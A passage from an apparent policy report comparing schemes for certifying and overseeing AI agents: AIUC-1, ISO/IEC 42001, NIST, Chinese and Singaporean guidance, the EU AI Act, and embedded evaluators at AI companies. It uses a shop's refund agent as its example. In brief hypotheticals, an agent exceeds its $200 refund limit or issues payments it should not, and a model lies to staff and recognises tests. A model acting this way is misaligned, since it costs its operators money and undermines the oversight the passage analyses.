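AIUC already runs thousands of tests, so it could fill the two empty rows in its column fairly cheaply. It would have to publish the number of tests and failures for each kind of behaviour, and test the agent on ordinary requests as well as attacks. For the $200 rule, about $300 worth of clean runs on realistic emails would be enough.

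ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't test agents, so it can't fill those rows. But if the vendor replaces the model, a certified management system gives the shop some reason to think that a responsible person reviewed the change. Schellman and Zeltser both recommend combining ISO/IEC 42001 with AIUC-1 for this reason.

AIUC-1 also requires a vendor to define which changes need approval and name an approver for each. The standard's examples include choosing a new model, adding or removing safeguards, and any change that shifts test results by 10 percent. The 10 percent threshold is loose for a safety rule. If new tool descriptions made the refund agent break the $200 rule in 5 percent of large requests, its test score might fall only from 100 to 95 percent.

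The next outside test could also be almost three months away. At one unapproved refund of $340 a day, the shop would lose about $30,000 by then, far more than it would lose if it compared payments with approvals every week. The quarterly tests are a big improvement on an annual audit, but they don't replace the shop's own checks.

### Guidance in the United States, China and Singapore

In the United States, NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in early 2026. NIST says it will produce voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, work on open-source protocols for agents, and research agent security and identity. Besides safety, the programme is meant to promote adoption and secure American dominance in the technology.

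The first steps were consultations. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists a request for information on securing agents (comments due by March 9), a series of listening sessions on barriers to adoption, and a concept paper on identity (comments due by April 2). Identity matters because a payment system that can verify which agent sent a call can reject a refund order from the shop's fraud-checking agent, which should not be issuing payments. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on incidents, but an agent can't be certified against any of this yet.

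China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry issued guidelines on agents on May 8, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. They call for technical standards and for safety and security, but Xinhua's notice doesn't mention a certificate for agents. The guidelines also list 19 areas where agents should be used, from scientific research to consumer spending.

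Secondary accounts that say these guidelines became enforceable on July 15, 2026 have probably confused them with separate rules on humanlike AI services. The notice does not give that date, and other reports give it for the separate rules. A company that sells a refund agent in China has reason to read both documents, because an agent that chats with customers in a friendly human voice might fall under the separate rules even if the guidelines on agents are not binding.

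Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had already published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework has four parts: limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users use agents responsibly. The second part is probably the hardest for the shop. The framework recommends human approval at important points, such as before an action that can't be undone, but also warns that people tend to trust a system that has worked well so far. A manager who has approved 200 accurate requests in a row may not read the request with the invented fire.

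### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. It has no separate category for agents, so its requirements depend mainly on what an agent is used for. Answering emails about returns isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the main requirement for the refund agent is that customers are clearly told they are dealing with an AI system.

That could change if the shop lets customers pay in instalments and has the agent decide who qualifies. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, so the agent's provider would have to carry out a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

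For most uses on the list, including credit, the provider carries out this check itself. In ISO/IEC terms, the result is a declaration, not a certificate. An outside body, called a notified body, is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. The CE mark on a credit-scoring agent therefore doesn't mean that anyone independent has tested it.

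The Act does better than the private schemes on one of the six blanks. Providers of high-risk systems must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The shop could then compare the accuracy of two agents, if their providers measured the same thing.

It also has a workable rule for changes. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. The rule resembles the FDA's change control plans for medical software and has the same weakness when a provider replaces an agent's model.

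Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the duties for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. Providers should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, because summaries written before the proposal may be out of date.

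### Evaluators inside AI companies

All of these schemes assess a product or an organisation from outside and at set times. In autumn 2026, two AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff members now have access similar to its employees'. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope.

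The terms on publication differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company veto a report? | No | They publish independently |
| Can it remove material? | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Can it delay a report? | Not among the announced terms | It can request a delay |

Anthropic's terms are an improvement on those for METR's earlier review of its risk report, because the company could have vetoed that review. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

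These arrangements aren't certification, because a certifier passes or fails a system against written requirements, while an embedded evaluator can investigate anything that looks worrying. For example, a certifier who tests the $200 rule will learn how often the agent breaks it. An evaluator who can read internal records might discover that the underlying model often lies to the company's own staff when they turn down its requests, even if no written requirement covers such lying.

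This freedom makes the findings hard for a buyer to use. They concern the developer and its models, but the shop needs to know about one agent with four tools and a refund policy. The shop's certifier could make better use of them. For example, if an evaluator reported that a model recognises most tests as tests, the certifier would have good reason to replay real emails instead of writing new ones.

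Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank can't remove its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by agreement and can only publish its findings. If its staff found a model unsafe to release, Anthropic would still decide whether to release it.
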